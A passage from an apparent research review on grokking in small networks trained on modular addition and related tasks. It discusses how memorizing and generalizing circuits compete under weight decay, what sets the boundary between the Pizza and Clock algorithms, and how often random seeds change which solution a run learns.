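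He and colleagues describe the memorized solution as a perturbed version of the final one, with several frequencies in each neuron. The winning and losing frequencies occupy the same neurons, so memorization and generalization are less separate here than in sparse parity, where most of the neurons that memorized were different from those that generalized. Circuit efficiency may still explain why the losing frequencies are pruned. According to the margin calculation for squared activations, a neuron of a given size adds most to the right answers' lead when it carries only one frequency.

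He and colleagues also found that memorization happened in two stages. Their network adds its two inputs before doing anything else, so it can't tell 3 + 5 from 5 + 3. It first fitted the sums that were in the training set in both orders, while its accuracy on those that appeared in only one order fell to zero. It then learned the sums that appeared in one order. About 72% of the held-out sums have their mirror image in the training set, so the network can answer them without having learned to add. Only the remaining 28%, about 37 sums, test whether it has generalized. Dating the transition from overall test accuracy could therefore give the wrong timing.

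One strategy can also replace another for reasons other than weight norm. Varma and colleagues suggested that efficiency explains why in-context learning fades without weight decay but persists with it. But the equations of Singh and colleagues produce the same kind of replacement with no weight decay.

### Does the jump make the choice?

A sudden jump in accuracy can come from gradual changes. In the simulation with two lookup tables, the network answers a test example correctly once the generalizing table is stronger than the memorizing one. If the generalizing table's strength rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.6 while the memorizing table's falls from 0.6 to 0.4, test accuracy goes from 0 to 100% when they cross. Someone who tracked only accuracy would date the change to that moment, although both strengths had been changing for some time.

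The results of He and colleagues suggest that the jump reveals an earlier selection, and that the surviving frequency was already ahead when weight decay began to remove the others. But their measures of concentration and alignment are averages over all the neurons, so they show that pruning takes place but not how often a neuron's leading frequency at the end of memorization is also its final one.

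Evidence from other networks gives less support for early selection. In sparse parity, the future winners could not be identified by their average norm until just before the transition. Their weights may have been turning toward the three relevant inputs without growing, so a measure of direction might have identified them sooner. Zhong and colleagues examined one transformer with ordinary attention at several points in training and found an early Pizza-like pattern that gradually disappeared, so a prediction based on that pattern would have been wrong.

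Selection may also continue after the first jump. Varma and colleagues suspect that each plateau in their slow runs ended when gradient descent strengthened a more efficient generalizing circuit that took longer to learn. In Schiffman's transformers, the number of rotations kept growing long after the networks generalized, as long as weight decay stayed on.

Repeating the twin experiment of Kwok and colleagues with copies taken and disturbed at several steps before the jump could show when a neuron's frequency becomes fixed. With eleven equally likely frequencies, copies would match on 9% of neurons by chance. If copies made at step 0 already match on about 90%, the initial weights largely determine the frequencies. If copies made at step 0 match on few neurons but copies made at step 1,000 match on most, the frequencies become fixed during memorization. If the match rate stays low for all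 copies made before the test loss falls, they become fixed during the transition.

Researchers could also test causation by swapping the magnitudes of a neuron's two leading frequencies just before the jump. If the neuron then ends with the other frequency, the outcome depended on which magnitude was larger and was still reversible at that point. A second test could use ungrokking. Researchers would shrink a network's dataset until it can no longer add, then restore the full table and see whether the same frequencies return.

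### The boundary between Pizza and Clock

A transition over settings compares networks that have already generalized, so it is closer to the question of which algorithm a run will learn. Zhong and colleagues mapped one by varying how much a transformer could use attention. They replaced its attention weights M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a table of ones and α is the attention rate. If ordinary attention gives the two inputs weights of 0.7 and 0.3, an attention rate of 0.5 changes them to 0.85 and 0.65. At a rate of 0, both weights are always 1. Lowering the rate thus makes attention less responsive to the input, but it also raises the total weight from 1 to 2. The design does not separate these two effects, although the network can compensate for a change in scale by adjusting its other weights.

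In one experiment, Zhong and colleagues fixed the width at 128 and drew the attention rate at random between 0 and 1. In another, they also drew the width at random, between 32 and 512. Each run used 80% of the table for p = 59 and lasted 20,000 passes. The map shows only runs that had circular embeddings and perfect accuracy on held-out sums.

Low attention rates mostly gave networks that the researchers' measures classed as Pizza, and high rates gave Clock. To draw the boundary, they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each class from the settings. The boundary was almost a straight line in attention rate and width, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn Clock. The pattern also appeared when the researchers used a smoother activation function, gave the two inputs separate embeddings or added an equals sign to the input.

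After seeing the results, Zhong and colleagues proposed that a wider network is more likely to learn Pizza, unless attention is stronger, because Pizza relies on the linear layers while Clock relies on attention. Widening the network gives the linear layers longer lists of numbers to work with, but each attention weight remains a single number.

They did test one extrapolation. Extending the boundary to a width of 1,024 suggested that Pizza could appear even with ordinary attention. After several tries, they got a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which clearly meets their definition of Pizza. This shows that Pizza is possible at that width, but we can't tell how common it is without knowing the number of tries.

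A fitted line is also little evidence of how sharp the change is, because logistic regression will fit a boundary to a gradual change too. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks near the line may be hybrids, with some circles working as Clock and others as Pizza. They drew new settings for each run instead of training many seeds at the same settings, so the map doesn't directly estimate how often two seeds at the same point learn different algorithms.

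Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many networks at each end of the scale, with attention rates of 0 and 1. Networks with ordinary attention varied widely on both measures, and neither measure always separated the two groups. They compared the groups using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The distance was 0.77 for average gradient symmetricity but only 0.21 for average distance irrelevance, so the attention rate predicts the first measure much better than the second, at least under these training settings, which differed from those of Zhong and colleagues. The distances between networks that add their embeddings and networks that join them end to end were larger, at 1.38 and 1.25. The researchers tested no attention rates between 0 and 1, so they did not test whether the boundary itself exists.

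McCracken and colleagues found their approximate Chinese remainder scheme in both a Pizza network and a Clock network. Under their broader definition of an algorithm, the boundary between Pizza and Clock networks therefore does not separate two algorithms.

### Runs that fall into clusters

Training many seeds at each setting makes a threshold easier to see. In the long-addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly, when depth reached three layers or width reached two attention heads.

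The most common accuracy jumped only at a larger size, where successful runs became the majority. If the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60%, for example, the most common result changes from failure to success, although each run's chance of success has risen by only 20 percentage points. Nothing inside the networks need change for the majority to switch. Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which the successful cluster first appears as the minimum capacity for the task.

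The runs also formed clusters when Zhao and colleagues recorded the highest loss on any digit, which varies continuously. They added this measure because all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a sum as right only if every digit is right, could have produced the clusters. Under that scoring, a network that gets each digit right 98% of the time gets only 45% of 40-digit sums right. The losses of their retrained language models on multiple-choice questions formed clusters too, while the same models' ordinary training losses formed a single smooth peak. Models with similar training losses can therefore fall into separate groups on a particular skill.

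### When seeds matter most

Suppose a run learns algorithm A when the combined effect of its settings and seed exceeds a threshold, and the seeds' contributions follow a normal distribution. The table shows what happens as the settings move away from the point where half the runs learn A.

| Distance of the settings from the even split, in standard deviations of the seeds' effect | Share of runs that learn A | Chance that two seeds disagree |
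|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

Part of this is true by definition. A boundary between two outcomes is where neither has a clear majority, so seeds must disagree there. Only the claim that disagreement disappears on both sides needs evidence.

In several experiments, runs split into distinct groups only at certain settings. When Zhao and colleagues retrained a small Qwen model, the runs formed two clear groups only near one data mixture, and a model three times as large showed no such split in accuracy at that mixture. The sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues divided evenly only in a narrow range of embedding sizes, with a single solution at each extreme.

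Differences in circuit efficiency may explain such a band. Varma and colleagues found that efficiency varies considerably between seeds, which shifts the critical dataset size from run to run. In the invented example above, if the norm needed for generalizing varies between 18 and 22, the critical size varies between 810 and 1,210 examples. The outcome can then depend on the seed at 1,000 examples but not at 250 or 4,000. Varma and colleagues relied on this variation to find semi-grokking. They trained many seeds near the critical size, hoping that some would have evenly matched circuits.

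The question-formation task, in which networks move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's, is an exception. Zhao and colleagues repeated it with 80 seeds for each mixture of sentences. When 10% of the sentences encouraged the main-clause rule, average accuracy on the test of that rule rose sharply and the runs split between the two rules, as expected. But the runs also split at 90% and 100%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that even the data most favorable to the main-clause rule may lack the variety needed to rule out the first-auxiliary rule.

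Depth had a different effect. At 90%, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy and mostly applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, and some scored 0%. The six-layer networks were individually more consistent but still disagreed with one another. The seed can therefore matter even far from a known threshold, and only repeated runs at the settings of interest can show whether it does.

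Some of the disagreement near a boundary may also come from the order of the data or from rounding errors, which no rule based on the initial weights can predict.

### Choosing among solutions that generalize

Circuit efficiency explains why a network trained on enough data should eventually stop memorizing, and it could also rank the generalizing circuits. Varma and colleagues speculate that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others, and that the initial weights determine which set a run finds. The margins calculated earlier for p = 59 make the difference in efficiency plausible, since frequencies 1 and 2 together need about twelve times the total strength of frequencies 1 and 9 to separate right answers from wrong ones equally well.

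If gradient descent could always move to a more efficient circuit, weight decay would eliminate poor combinations like 1 and 2. Something like this happened when Ding and colleagues started networks from one or two randomly chosen frequencies, and several deleted frequencies grew back. But Varma and colleagues still found large differences in efficiency between trained networks. If those networks had finished changing, many must have stopped at circuits that were not the most efficient available. Predicting a run therefore requires knowing which end points training can reach from a given start, as well as how efficient they are. Efficiency can't predict which of several symmetric copies a network will learn, because the copies are equally efficient.

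Clock and Pizza are not symmetric copies, so efficiency might explain the boundary between them. To test this, an experimenter could train several networks of each type at different widths and attention rates, and measure the norm that each type needs for a given margin. If weight decay selects the more efficient algorithm, Pizza should need the smaller norm on its side of the boundary, Clock should need the smaller norm on the other side, and the two should need about the same norm at the boundary. If the norms don't cross there, something else must determine which algorithm a network learns, such as which circuit forms first.
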